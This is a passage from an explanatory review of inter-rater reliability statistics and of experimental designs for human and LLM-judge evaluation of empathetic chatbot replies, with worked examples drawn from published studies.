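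Koo and Li warn that no standard value marks acceptable reliability, but they offer widely used labels. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of scans of repaired heel fractures, uses Cicchetti's more generous labels. Landis and Koch's labels are the usual ones for kappa, a different coefficient covered below.

| Koo and Li, for ICC | Cicchetti, for ICC | Landis and Koch, for kappa |
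|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50: poor | Below 0.40: poor | Below 0: poor |
| 0.50 to 0.75: moderate | 0.40 to 0.59: fair | 0 to 0.20: slight |
| 0.75 to 0.90: good | 0.60 to 0.74: good | 0.21 to 0.40: fair |
| Above 0.90: excellent | 0.75 and above: excellent | 0.41 to 0.60: moderate |
| | | 0.61 to 0.80: substantial |
| | | Above 0.80: almost perfect |

Depending on which set of labels a paper cites, an ICC of 0.45 is poor or fair and an ICC of 0.78 is good or excellent, so the number is more useful than the label.

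Koo and Li apply their labels to the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the data reasonably support, instead of the single estimate. In one of their examples, the ICC of 0.932 sounds excellent, but the interval runs from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call it good to excellent. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of answers to dental patients, used the bootstrap, which is one way to calculate such an interval. The researchers drew 5,000 new samples of the 132 answers at random, with repeats allowed, keeping each answer's three scores together. They recalculated the ICC for each sample and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

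### Weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

The other common coefficients compare the raters' actual agreement or disagreement with what would be expected by chance. They differ in how chance is defined and in how they treat ratings that are close but not identical.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. In its basic form a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5, which makes little sense on a rating scale. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

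weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

With quadratic weights, the disagreement on a reply is the square of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 3 counts nine times as much as a gap of 1. With linear weights, it counts three times as much. The expected disagreement is the average over all pairings of one rater's scores with the other's. For raters A and B above, the observed squared gap is always 1 and the expected one is 3.72, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1 / 3.72, or 0.73.

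Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha's expected disagreement comes from comparing every pair of scores, regardless of who gave them. This lets it handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and any type of scale. If researchers treat the 1-to-5 scores as equally spaced, the expected squared gap for the five replies is 3.58 and alpha is 0.72. Geijer and colleagues list one drawback, that alpha doesn't separate a rater's steady leniency from random disagreement.

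Gwet's AC1 starts from the share of replies on which raters agree exactly. It then corrects for chance differently from kappa:

AC1 = (pa − pe) / (1 − pe)

pe = (1 / (Q − 1)) × the sum, over the Q categories, of π × (1 − π)

Here pa is the observed agreement and π is the share of all scores that fall in a category. Basic kappa uses the same first line, but its pe is the chance that two raters would match if each scored at random in their usual proportions. When nearly all the scores fall in one category, pe is small for AC1 and large for kappa. A weighted version, AC2, gives partial credit when scores are close but not identical.

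These differences are not minor. The table gives every coefficient for the same ten scores, in which B always scores one point above A.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| AC1 | −0.24 |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.19 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.36 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, equal steps | 0.72 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.73 |
| AC2, quadratic | 0.77 |
| ICC(A,1) | 0.77 |
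| ICC(C,1) | 1.00 |

A paper could truthfully describe these two raters as never agreeing or as perfectly consistent. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that this lets researchers who want to defend a rating method search for the coefficient that makes it look best. A reported "agreement of 0.77" is therefore suspect if the paper doesn't name the coefficient.

### When nearly every score is a 5

Raters often give most of a modern LLM's replies a 4 or 5. This ceiling effect does odd things to agreement.

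Suppose raters A and B score 100 replies for fluency. They both score 90 of the replies as 5. On five of the others, A gives a 5 and B gives a 4, and on the last five the scores are reversed. Raw agreement is 90%. Each rater has scored 95 replies as 5 and five replies as 4, so kappa's expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. This is slightly higher than the raw agreement, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If only the two scores in use count as categories, AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. If all five points on the scale count as categories, AC1 rises to about 0.90.

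Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and recommend AC1 partly for this reason. It also appears in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, where one pair of raters' judgements gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

But kappa correctly reflects that the raters never agreed on which of the 100 replies deserved less than a 5. Each rater found five, and the two sets don't overlap. ICC(C,1) is also about −0.05, and weighting kappa makes no difference because every disagreement is one point. AC1 reflects the raters' agreement that most of the replies are fluent, but no coefficient can show which replies are more fluent than others, because the scores contain no usable information about that.

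Geijer and colleagues warn that kappa depends so much on the mix of scores that values from different studies are comparable only in broad terms. They add that Landis and Koch's labels don't fit AC1, so an AC1 of 0.89 isn't automatically "almost perfect".

The ICC falls for the same reason. If the variance between replies is 1.0 and the remaining variance is 0.25, the consistency ICC is 0.80. If the replies become more alike and the variance between them drops to 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.29, even though the raters are just as careful.

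In *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models* (Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues, 2026), five psychiatrists scored 50 psychological profiles that GPT-4.1 had written after talking with volunteers. About 76% of their scores were 4 or 5. On one criterion, the profiles' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.18, and the ICC for the mean of the five raters was 0.24. On another, the standard deviation was 0.63 and the ICC was 0.84. Epifani and colleagues attribute the low ICC to the narrow spread of scores, not to the psychiatrists reading the profiles differently.

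Changing the agreement coefficient doesn't fix a ceiling effect, so researchers have to change the task. They can use harder messages, or anchors that leave more room at the top of the scale. They can also split the question in two. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support from LLMs, raters first marked whether a behaviour was present and scored it from 1 to 4 only if it was. One reason for the split was that weighted kappa becomes unstable when a behaviour is rare and ratings cluster at the bottom of the scale instead of the top.

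### What extra raters add

Averages are more reliable than single scores because independent errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater's reliability is R, the reliability of the mean of k raters is:

R(k) = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

In Yu and colleagues' kidney-disease study, the reliability of the empathy scores was 0.552 for one clinician. For the mean of five clinicians, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 5 × 0.552 / (1 + 4 × 0.552) = 0.860, which matches the value they report. By Koo and Li's labels, reliability was poor to moderate for a single clinician (confidence interval 0.496 to 0.608) and good for the mean of five (0.831 to 0.886). The formula gives 0.79 for three clinicians, the usual number in chatbot studies. Reaching 0.90 would have taken eight.

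Averaging ratings improves reliability only a little when raters barely agree. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, a study of answers for back-surgery patients, reports a reliability of 0.154 for one rater's relevance scores and only 0.353 for the mean of three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take 17 raters to reach 0.75, and rewriting the scoring guide would be less work.

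A paper that reports the intraclass correlation only for the mean rating can make its raters look more alike than they are. Koo and Li advise choosing the form of the correlation that matches how people will use the ratings. If a company plans to have one employee score each reply, the figure for a mean of five raters doesn't measure how reliable that employee's scores will be.

The formula also assumes that the raters work independently. As ten Hove and colleagues stress, the ICC no longer measures reliability if the raters discuss their scores and settle on a compromise before it is calculated. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by having their clinicians practise on 30 answers to other questions, discuss the disagreements, and then score the study's 252 answers alone. They left the practice answers out of the analysis.

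Nor can extra raters remove an error that they all share, such as mistaking length for warmth.

### Agreement about replies and agreement about chatbots

Researchers can calculate an ICC from raters' scores for individual replies or from their average scores for each chatbot, and the two results can be very different.

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5, 3, 5, 3 (mean 4) | 3, 1, 3, 1 (mean 2) |
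| Rater B | 3, 5, 3, 5 (mean 4) | 1, 3, 1, 3 (mean 2) |

Raters A and B agree that chatbot X is better than chatbot Y by exactly two points, so the ICC on the averages is 1.00. Within each chatbot, though, B marks down every reply that A prefers, and the ICC on the eight individual replies is 0. The disagreements about single replies run in both directions, so they cancel in the average, while the real difference between the chatbots remains.

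Badawi and colleagues calculated their ICCs this way, on averages over 1,000 conversations for each of nine LLMs. For informativeness, one LLM judge reached an ICC of 0.915 against the human experts, and its average score was within about 0.1 of theirs. But the mean squared difference between its scores and theirs was 0.83, or a typical gap of about 0.9 points, which almost certainly reflects differences on individual replies. The judge would be useful for ranking LLMs but unreliable for deciding whether a particular reply deserved a 3 or a 4.

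Agreement can be measured at either level, depending on how the ratings will be used. A paper that compares chatbots needs agreement on average scores. Flagging bad replies, or training a chatbot on the score of each reply as Zou and colleagues did, requires agreement on the scores for individual replies.

High agreement on averages also calls for some caution, because nine LLMs give only nine rows of data, however many conversations are averaged for each. Koo and Li suggest at least 30 varied items and three raters. With fewer, the confidence interval can be so wide that even a high estimate is weak evidence of agreement. Including one obviously weak system also raises the ICC, because it adds real variance that every rater notices. In Badawi and colleagues' study, the experts gave one small model an average of 3.64 and all the others at least 4.16.

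Averaging over more replies also doesn't cancel a rater's steady preference for one chatbot's style, such as its use of bullet points.

### Why a composite can look too reliable

Some papers support a composite score by showing that its parts go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's), which in its standardised form is the Spearman-Brown formula with criteria in place of raters:

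alpha = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of criteria and r is the average correlation between them. Four criteria with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.63, and with 0.8 they give 0.94. A halo effect could produce the second figure, even though it looks like excellent reliability. A rater who forms one general impression of each dialogue and gives that same score on all four criteria gets an alpha of 1.00, even if no other rater would agree with any of the scores.

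Errors shared across criteria can also distort estimates of agreement between raters. Suppose that the true variance and one rater's error variance are both 1 on each criterion, so each rating has a reliability of 0.50, and that the four true qualities are perfectly correlated. If the rater's errors on the four criteria are independent, averaging the ratings cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the composite's reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. If the errors are identical because they all come from one overall impression, averaging doesn't reduce them and the reliability stays at 0.50. A researcher who applies the formula without checking that the errors are independent would report 0.80 in both cases.

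This is a realistic worry, since the scores Epifani and colleagues' psychiatrists gave on two supposedly separate criteria correlated at 0.83 to 0.97. Criteria can also correlate because they are really linked. For example, a chatbot that misunderstands the user will probably be both less coherent and less empathetic. The correlation alone is not enough to tell a halo effect from a real link. It is safer to calculate each rater's composite first, and then the ICC of those composites between raters.

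It also helps to check whether a reported alpha was computed across criteria or across raters. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* computes Cronbach's alpha across raters. This equals ICC(C,k), the consistency of the average of k raters. Alpha then does describe agreement between people, though it ignores differences in how leniently they rate.

### What a paper should report

Most of these problems are easy to spot if a paper gives enough detail. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), a version of guidelines by Kottner and colleagues, asks authors to describe the measuring instrument, the things rated and the kind of people who rated them. Koo and Li ask for the exact form of the ICC, the software and the confidence interval. For ratings of chatbot replies, a minimum would be:

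- the coefficient and its form, such as ICC(A,1) or kappa with quadratic weights
- the unit, meaning single replies or averages for each chatbot
- the number of raters, whether each scored everything, and whether the figure is for one rater or for the mean
- the 95% confidence interval
- the share of scores at each point from 1 to 5, for each criterion

Publishing the variance between replies, the variance in rater leniency and the remaining variance, as ten Hove and colleagues recommend, would also let anyone planning a new study work out how reliable the ratings would be with a different number of raters.

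An adequate report can be short, as in this invented example: "Three crowdworkers each scored all 200 replies. For empathy, with single replies as the unit, ICC(A,1) was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.57), and the ICC for the mean of three raters was 0.73. Of the 600 empathy scores, 4% were 1, 9% were 2, 25% were 3, 41% were 4 and 21% were 5."

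## Experiments that rate or compare systems

Most papers that use the four ratings try to show that one chatbot writes better replies than others. In the best-known example, from 2023, Qian and colleagues compared ChatGPT with five older chatbots. Far stronger LLMs have since replaced that version of ChatGPT, so the result is mostly of historical interest, but it is hard to interpret for reasons that also apply to newer comparisons.

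### ChatGPT against five older chatbots

Three annotators read 100 conversations from EmpatheticDialogues and scored each chatbot's next reply. They saw the six replies in random order, and majority vote settled disagreements. Qian and colleagues don't explain what happened if all three gave different scores.

Four of the older chatbots (EmpHi, KEMP, CEM and CASE) were small models built for empathetic conversation. BlenderBot was a general chatbot with extra training on EmpatheticDialogues. ChatGPT had no such training, but its prompt included five example conversations from that dataset and told it to acknowledge the speaker's feelings as much as possible. That instruction is close to the annotators' definition of empathy, so the test measured ChatGPT together with a well-chosen prompt.

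| Criterion | ChatGPT | BlenderBot | CEM | CASE | EmpHi | KEMP | *ChatGPT's lead over CEM* | *Gap between best and worst* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.64 | 3.89 | 3.08 | 3.04 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| Coherence | 4.68 | 3.81 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 2.79 | 1.62 | 1.89 |
| Informativeness | 4.04 | 3.54 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Fluency | 4.75 | 4.46 | 4.26 | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.14 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

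The chatbots differ least in fluency. The best and worst are 0.64 points apart, less than half the gap on any other criterion. The older chatbots wrote readable sentences that often had little to do with the conversation. When a speaker described being scared to get on a train, EmpHi answered, "What a lot of fun. What kind of car do you have?" A rater could reasonably give that reply a 5 for fluency and a 1 for coherence.

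Qian and colleagues contradict themselves about fluency. They write in the text that the chatbots did not differ significantly on it, but in the caption to the scores they report significance at p < 0.01 without excluding fluency. A rough calculation suggests that each statement is partly right. If fluency scores have a standard deviation of one point, which is a high estimate when most scores are 4 or 5, the difference between two averages over 100 replies has a standard error of about 0.14. ChatGPT's lead of 0.49 over CEM is more than three times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The four small chatbots are within 0.15 of one another, which could easily be chance.

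The annotators also compared replies in pairs, choosing the better one on each criterion except fluency. On empathy, ChatGPT's reply beat CEM's in 89.3% of judgements and lost in 1.3%. It beat BlenderBot's in 74.7% and lost in 7.7%. With gaps this large, ratings and pairwise comparisons lead to the same conclusion.

The pairwise test was more useful than ratings for comparing versions of ChatGPT. One version worked out what the speaker was feeling and what had happened before replying. It won 59.3% of empathy comparisons against ordinary ChatGPT and lost 17.3%. Ratings might have missed much of that improvement, because ordinary ChatGPT already averaged 4.64 out of 5.

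### Scores depend on the competition

Qian and colleagues noticed that the older chatbots scored lower than they had in earlier papers. They think ChatGPT's replies raised the annotators' standards, which is plausible and is what psychologists call a contrast effect. For example, when one speaker was sad because the girl of his dreams seemed to like someone else, CEM replied, "Well, you will be fine." That might seem mildly kind on its own, but it looks careless beside a reply that discusses how to talk to her.

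The tests of the E-CORE chatbot, published the same year, offer a partial check. They also used three annotators, 100 EmpatheticDialogues conversations and a scale from 1 to 5, and they included CEM and KEMP but no LLM such as ChatGPT.

| Chatbot and criterion | E-CORE tests | Tests with ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, empathy | 3.60 | 3.08 | −0.52 |
| CEM, coherence or relevance | 3.77 | 3.06 | −0.71 |
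| CEM, fluency | 3.92 | 4.26 | +0.34 |
| KEMP, empathy | 3.62 | 2.83 | −0.79 |
| KEMP, coherence or relevance | 3.86 | 2.79 | −1.07 |
| KEMP, fluency | 3.88 | 4.14 | +0.26 |

The lower scores for empathy and coherence fit the contrast explanation. The higher scores for fluency don't, because ChatGPT was also the most fluent chatbot and should have made the others look worse. Different scoring guides probably explain the increase. The E-CORE guide reserved a 5 for human-like, grammatical text, whereas Qian's annotators only judged whether a reply was readable. But if a different guide can raise a score by 0.3, it could also explain some of the lower scores. A proper test of the contrast explanation would have one group of raters score the older chatbots' replies alone and another group score the same replies mixed with ChatGPT's.

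Scores from different papers can't be combined in one ranking. The better version of E-CORE averaged 4.08 for empathy in its own tests, and BlenderBot averaged 3.89 in the tests with ChatGPT. Neither study compared the two, so these scores don't show that E-CORE is the more empathetic chatbot.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues at Facebook AI (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that the pool of crowdworkers changes over time, so old models often have to be rated again when a new one is added to the comparison. They also warn that the first model a person rates can affect their scores for later ones. Randomizing the order can't remove a contrast effect when every older model's reply appears next to one from ChatGPT.

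### Choosing between two replies

Sabour and colleagues, who built CEM, had already rejected scores from 1 to 5 in 2021 because people use the scale differently. They also objected to the usual alternative of asking workers which reply they preferred without saying what to look for, since one worker might choose the warmer reply and another the more useful one. Instead, they asked workers to choose the better reply separately for coherence, empathy and informativeness.

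Three crowdworkers judged each of 100 sampled pairs of replies, one from CEM and one from a rival chatbot. The published percentages suggest that each of the three rivals had its own 100 pairs, which makes 300 judgements per criterion for each. Workers could declare a tie, but the instructions encouraged them to pick a winner. The table gives the percentages of judgements that CEM won and lost.

| Rival | Coherence | Empathy | Informativeness |
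|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 53.6 to 37.6 | 52.0 to 38.0 | 61.0 to 30.6 |
| MIME | 52.0 to 42.3 | 50.3 to 41.6 | 48.6 to 45.0 |
| EmpDG | 46.3 to 42.6 | 54.3 to 33.3 | 47.6 to 43.3 |

Raters choosing between two replies reached no more than moderate agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 across the nine comparisons.

CEM won all nine comparisons, but some of the wins are weak evidence. Against EmpDG on coherence, it won about 139 judgements and lost 128, and Sabour and colleagues mark this lead as significant at the 0.1 level. Against MIME on informativeness, it had the same lead of 11, winning 146 and losing 135, but they don't mark it as significant. In either comparison, if the two chatbots were equally good, CEM would lead by at least 11 about 27% of the time by chance.

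Later papers kept the format. In *An Iterative Associative Memory Model for Empathetic Response Generation*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2024) had three crowdworkers compare their chatbot, IAMM, with two rivals on empathy, relevance and fluency. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 to 0.46. The fluency judgements again showed almost no difference between systems. Against ESCM, one of the rivals, IAMM won 18.0% of them, lost 16.8% and tied 65%. Yang and colleagues count this as a win, but a margin of 1.2 percentage points hardly supports that.

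The win rates in the CEM and IAMM studies are hard to compare because ties made up 6% to 12% of judgements in the CEM study and 42% to 65% in the IAMM study. On empathy, CEM beat MoEL in 52.0% of judgements, and IAMM beat SEEK in 33.6%. When ties are left out, CEM won 58% of the remaining judgements and IAMM won 62%.

### Longer replies look more informative

CEM's weakest result on informativeness was against MIME, whose replies averaged 12.8 words to CEM's 9.6. Sabour and colleagues suggest that some workers treated the extra words as extra information. MIME's replies also had fewer distinct two-word phrases than CEM's, which supports this explanation a little.

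Raters can mistake a longer reply for a more informative one. Take two invented replies to someone who missed a promotion. "That is really awful and I am so very sorry to hear it" has 13 words and gives no information, while "Could you ask for feedback before the next round?" has nine words and makes a suggestion. A worker going quickly through 100 pairs might still judge the first reply more informative.

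But this explanation is convenient for CEM, and the researchers came up with it only after seeing the result. They could have tested it by checking whether CEM did better in pairs of similar length. Longer replies often contain more information, so removing the whole effect of length would also remove some real differences in quality.

Reply length may also have affected ChatGPT's results. In the conversation about the girl, CEM's reply has five words, ordinary ChatGPT's has 24, and the reply from the version that first worked out the speaker's feelings has 48. That version beat ordinary ChatGPT on informativeness by 64.7% to 12.7%. Length can't fully explain the difference, because the longer reply mentions that the girl is out of the country and the shorter one doesn't. But Qian and colleagues don't give average lengths, so we can't tell how much length contributed.

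Some researchers now limit the length of replies, as Zou and colleagues did with their cap of 25 words, while others tell raters to ignore length. *CARE-MH* (2026), a project to make evaluations of mental health LLMs comparable, includes a prompt for scoring replies from 1 to 10 without letting length influence the result. The same prompt rewards replies that cover emotional, cognitive and situational aspects of the problem and offer clear next steps, which is hard to do in 20 words. The instruction may reduce the bias, but the criteria still favour long replies. Publishing the average length next to each score would take little effort and let readers judge whether length affected the scores.

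### What ratings and comparisons each miss

People use the rating scale differently, but this objection is weaker than it first seems. In the E-CORE tests, the three annotators' scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64, so they ranked the replies fairly similarly. Spearman's correlation ignores leniency, but leniency doesn't change the order of the chatbots when every annotator scores all of them. Annotators who rank the replies differently do harm a comparison, but they would disagree in a pairwise test too.

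A correlation of 0.64 cannot be compared directly with a kappa of 0.57, because the two coefficients measure different things. The studies found moderate agreement with both methods but did not establish which is more reliable.

Pairwise comparisons also do not measure absolute quality. In one example conversation from the CEM study, someone has decided they are ready for a puppy. MoEL replied, "That is good, I am glad you did not get a dog." MIME replied, "That is so sweet! I bet you are so proud!" A rater who had to choose would probably pick MIME, and the result would not show that both chatbots had misunderstood.

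Allowing ties doesn't show how good the two replies were. The E-CORE annotators could declare a tie when both replies were good or when both were bad, and about 43% of their judgements comparing one version of E-CORE with CEM were ties. Those ties mix pairs that would have scored 5 and 5 with pairs that would have scored 1 and 1. Someone deciding whether to offer a chatbot to distressed people needs to know which they were, and scores from 1 to 5 would roughly show this.

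Comparing every pair also takes more work as the number of systems grows. Six chatbots make 15 pairs and nine make 36. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing only their own chatbot with each rival, which leaves the rivals unranked against one another.

Smith and colleagues compared several ways of having people evaluate chatbots. Crowdworkers played a character and chatted with a chatbot for six messages each. Some saw two possible replies at every turn, chose the better one and continued the conversation from there. Others talked to a single chatbot, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. A third group compared two complete conversations, including ones in which a chatbot had talked to itself.

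None of the methods was best throughout:

- Choosing between replies at every turn worked well when the chatbots clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the conversation, for example because their developers had trained them on different data.
- Comparing whole conversations worked best when differences appeared only after several turns, or as a pattern across the conversation, such as reply length.
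- Rating one chatbot at a time worked well for chatbots that were alike except for a slight difference in quality, such as a larger and a smaller version of the same model.

The last result is surprising because pairwise comparison should have the advantage when differences are small. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one thing on a scale. Their workers judged preference, humanness and interestingness, so the findings may not carry over to empathy, but they are still evidence against a general rule that pairwise tests are more sensitive.

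### Counting behaviours instead

A rater can also mark whether each reply does a particular thing. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared this method with ratings of whole conversations, ratings of single replies, and pairwise comparisons. They collected 400 conversations between undergraduates and four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages each. Four of their eight rating criteria (emotion understanding, relevance, informativeness and grammaticality) are close to those in the four-criterion rubric.

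The behaviour method uses 16 yes-or-no labels. One marks replies that show understanding of someone's emotions and react appropriately, and another marks replies that misunderstand or react badly. Other labels cover ignoring what the user just said, repeating earlier information, and contradicting the user's account. A chatbot's result is the proportion of its replies with each label. If 6 of its 15 replies in a conversation show empathy and 3 misread the user, the results are 40% and 20%. These percentages are easier to interpret than an empathy score of 3.4, and they count good and bad replies separately.

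The annotators trained on three conversations that the researchers had written and labelled, and received an explanation of each mistake they made. Only those who made few mistakes on the last conversation could continue. Finch and colleagues concluded that behaviour labels suit this kind of evaluation better than ratings or pairwise comparisons. They designed the labelling method themselves, which is a reason for some caution, and they tested it on open-ended chat rather than emotional support.

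The labels would need changes for counselling, but one of them already marks replies that explore or ask about what the user has just said, which the rubric misses. A chatbot would earn this label if it asked the person who missed the promotion how bad the sleeplessness had become, though the question might not raise its scores for informativeness or fluency. Labelling takes more work than rating, since Finch and colleagues needed eight separate labelling tasks for each conversation but only one task to rate it on all eight criteria.

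Finch and colleagues' pilot study also shows that scores for single replies can be misleading. Ten students held 30-message conversations with six chatbots and rated each conversation's overall quality from 1 to 5. CEM averaged 1.1 over 12 conversations, and the best chatbot averaged 4.1. The researchers dropped CEM from the main study because it couldn't hold a satisfying conversation, although they considered its single replies reasonable. A year earlier, CEM had won all nine of its comparisons when workers saw one reply at a time.

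### Ratings of newer LLMs

*Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (January 2026) tested nine LLMs, each of which answered 500 mental health messages from people seeking help. Two raters with psychiatric training scored all 4,500 replies from 1 to 5 on six criteria, without knowing which LLM had written which reply. The average over all six criteria was 4.29. Safety averaged 4.89, interpretation 4.85, informativeness 4.11, helpfulness 4.06, empathy 4.03 and guidance 3.80.

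The overall average is inflated. Nearly every reply got a 5 for safety and interpretation, and without those two criteria the average falls to 4.00. The prompt also told the LLMs to be supportive and informative and to give clear guidance, which is much of what the raters scored.

The study does not report how much the two raters agreed. It uses "reliability" to mean how consistently an LLM scores well, rather than agreement between raters. Both raters were also co-authors, and outside raters would have better tested whether other clinicians read the criteria the same way. Badawi and colleagues' related benchmark of 1,000 messages does report agreement between experts and LLM judges.

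The table includes seven of the nine LLMs. The last column shows how often the raters named each LLM's reply as their favourite. They named a favourite for 260 of the 500 messages.

| LLM | Average, six criteria | Average, empathy | Empathy scores of 3 or lower | Times favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.70 | 4.38 | 14.4% | 123 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.05 | 23.2% | 22 at most |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.56 | 3.99 | 28.0% | 84 |
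| Llama 3.1 | 4.48 | 4.12 | 16.2% | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.16 | 3.86 | 26.4% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.12 | 3.66 | 45.6% | 1 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.60 | 3.64 | 43.8% | 0 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini have almost the same average, but the raters chose Gemini's reply as their favourite more than three times as often. The LLMs differ much more in how often they were the favourite than in their averages, partly because only the best reply to each message counts. The share of low scores is probably more useful for choosing a chatbot. GPT-4o had the highest empathy average, but about one in seven of its replies scored 3 or lower.

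Qwen 2.5's average seems to include zeros for failed replies. It produced no usable answer to a sample message about feeling that the world isn't real, and the raters' table gives it 0 on every criterion, although the scale starts at 1. Its scores also vary far more than those of most other LLMs. If about 6% of its replies failed and scored 0, that would explain both its average and its unusual spread. Its remaining replies would then average about 4.4, enough to move it from seventh place to fifth. Sometimes failing to answer a distressed person is a serious fault in a chatbot, but the failure rate should be reported separately, because averaging in the zeros makes Qwen 2.5's replies look mediocre.

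The study mainly concludes that LLMs have a "cognitive-affective gap", meaning they are better at giving information than emotional support. Its own averages don't show this clearly. Its cognitive criteria (guidance, informativeness and safety) average 4.27, and its affective criteria (empathy, helpfulness and interpretation) average 4.31. Guidance has the lowest average of the six. It would be safer to conclude that the LLMs avoided harm and understood the messages well, and were less consistent on the other four criteria.

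Later studies in 2026 use different criteria and sometimes different scales. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), a study of replies that validate a person's emotions, had people rate LLM replies and reference replies without knowing which were which. The six criteria included naturalness and emotional understanding. The three average scores for emotional understanding ranged from 5.35 to 5.92, so the scale must go above 5.

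High scores remain a problem on scales that stop at 5. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), five medical experts rated 120 simulated consultations by four LLMs, and median satisfaction was above 4.20 in all 32 scenarios. Medians that high suggest a ceiling effect, although these were general medical consultations and counselling might be harder.

Coherence ratings can still differ between systems when users rate their own conversations. In *Can Virtual Agents Care?* (2026), 21 participants talked to two versions of a support agent, one of which looked up relevant stored information before replying. That version averaged 4.02 for coherence and the other 3.02. Scores for the weaker version also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.26 against 0.60, so some participants found it much less coherent than others did. The sample is small, but a one-point gap is large for two agents built on an LLM.

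*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 LLMs with eight human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best LLMs scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy, 2.16 against 1.22. The experts scored higher for interviewing professionalism, 4.25 against 3.72, because they gathered clinical information more efficiently. On objective measures of clinical competence, the experts outscored the strongest medical LLM by an average of 37 percentage points.

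## How far human raters agree

A rating is of little use if it depends mainly on who gives it. Kumar and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this for empathy, comparing experts, crowdworkers and LLMs as raters of the same conversations. They released a preprint in 2025 and published the final version, with the same main conclusions, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026.

### Three experts and 200 conversations

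The sample has 50 conversations from each of four datasets. In every conversation, one side describes a difficulty and the other, a person and not a chatbot, tries to be supportive. Each dataset has its own questions for raters, 21 in total across the four.

Three of the authors acted as the experts. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. They read a brief overview, then answered the same questions as the crowdworkers without practising together. Communication researchers normally train their coders until they reach a set level of agreement, so Kumar and colleagues call their figures a conservative lower bound on what experts can achieve.

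The table shows the four sets of questions. The last column averages the quadratically weighted kappas between pairs of experts.

| Question set | Questions and scale | Typical conversation | Crowdworkers per conversation | Mean expert kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 3, from 1 to 5 | 5 messages, 75 words | 2 | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | 3, from 0 to 2 | Reddit post and reply, 72 words | 1 | 0.46 |
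| Perceived Empathy | 9, from 1 to 7 | Personal story and reply, 226 words | 2 to 4 | 0.60 |
| Lend an Ear | 6, from 1 to 5 | 13 messages, 385 words | 2 to 11 | 0.55 |

Across all the questions, kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Experts agreed least on the EmpatheticDialogues questions, from which the four-criterion rubric derives. The reported means for the two lowest sets, EmpatheticDialogues and EPITOME, differ slightly from the detailed results. Averaging the kappas for each pair of experts gives 0.44 for EmpatheticDialogues and 0.55 for EPITOME, so EmpatheticDialogues is still the lowest.

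The experts used each set of questions only on its own conversations, so the questions may not be the reason for the low agreement. A 75-word conversation gives a rater less evidence than a 385-word one. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the EPITOME conversations are as short as the 75-word ones and the experts agreed very well on one of the EPITOME questions.

For three of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues chose some conversations that crowdworkers had scored high and some they had scored low. Raters agree more easily when replies clearly differ. Agreement would probably be lower on replies from several modern chatbots, which are mostly of similar quality.

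### Empathy, relevance and fluency

The table gives the results for the three EmpatheticDialogues questions. Relevance is an older name for the rubric's term "coherence". The last two columns compare the median of the three experts' scores with the crowdworkers' average and with the scores of an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Question | Kappa for each pair of experts | Experts and crowdworkers | Experts and LLM |
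|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.51, 0.62, 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Relevance | 0.44, 0.58, 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Fluency | 0.28, 0.11, 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

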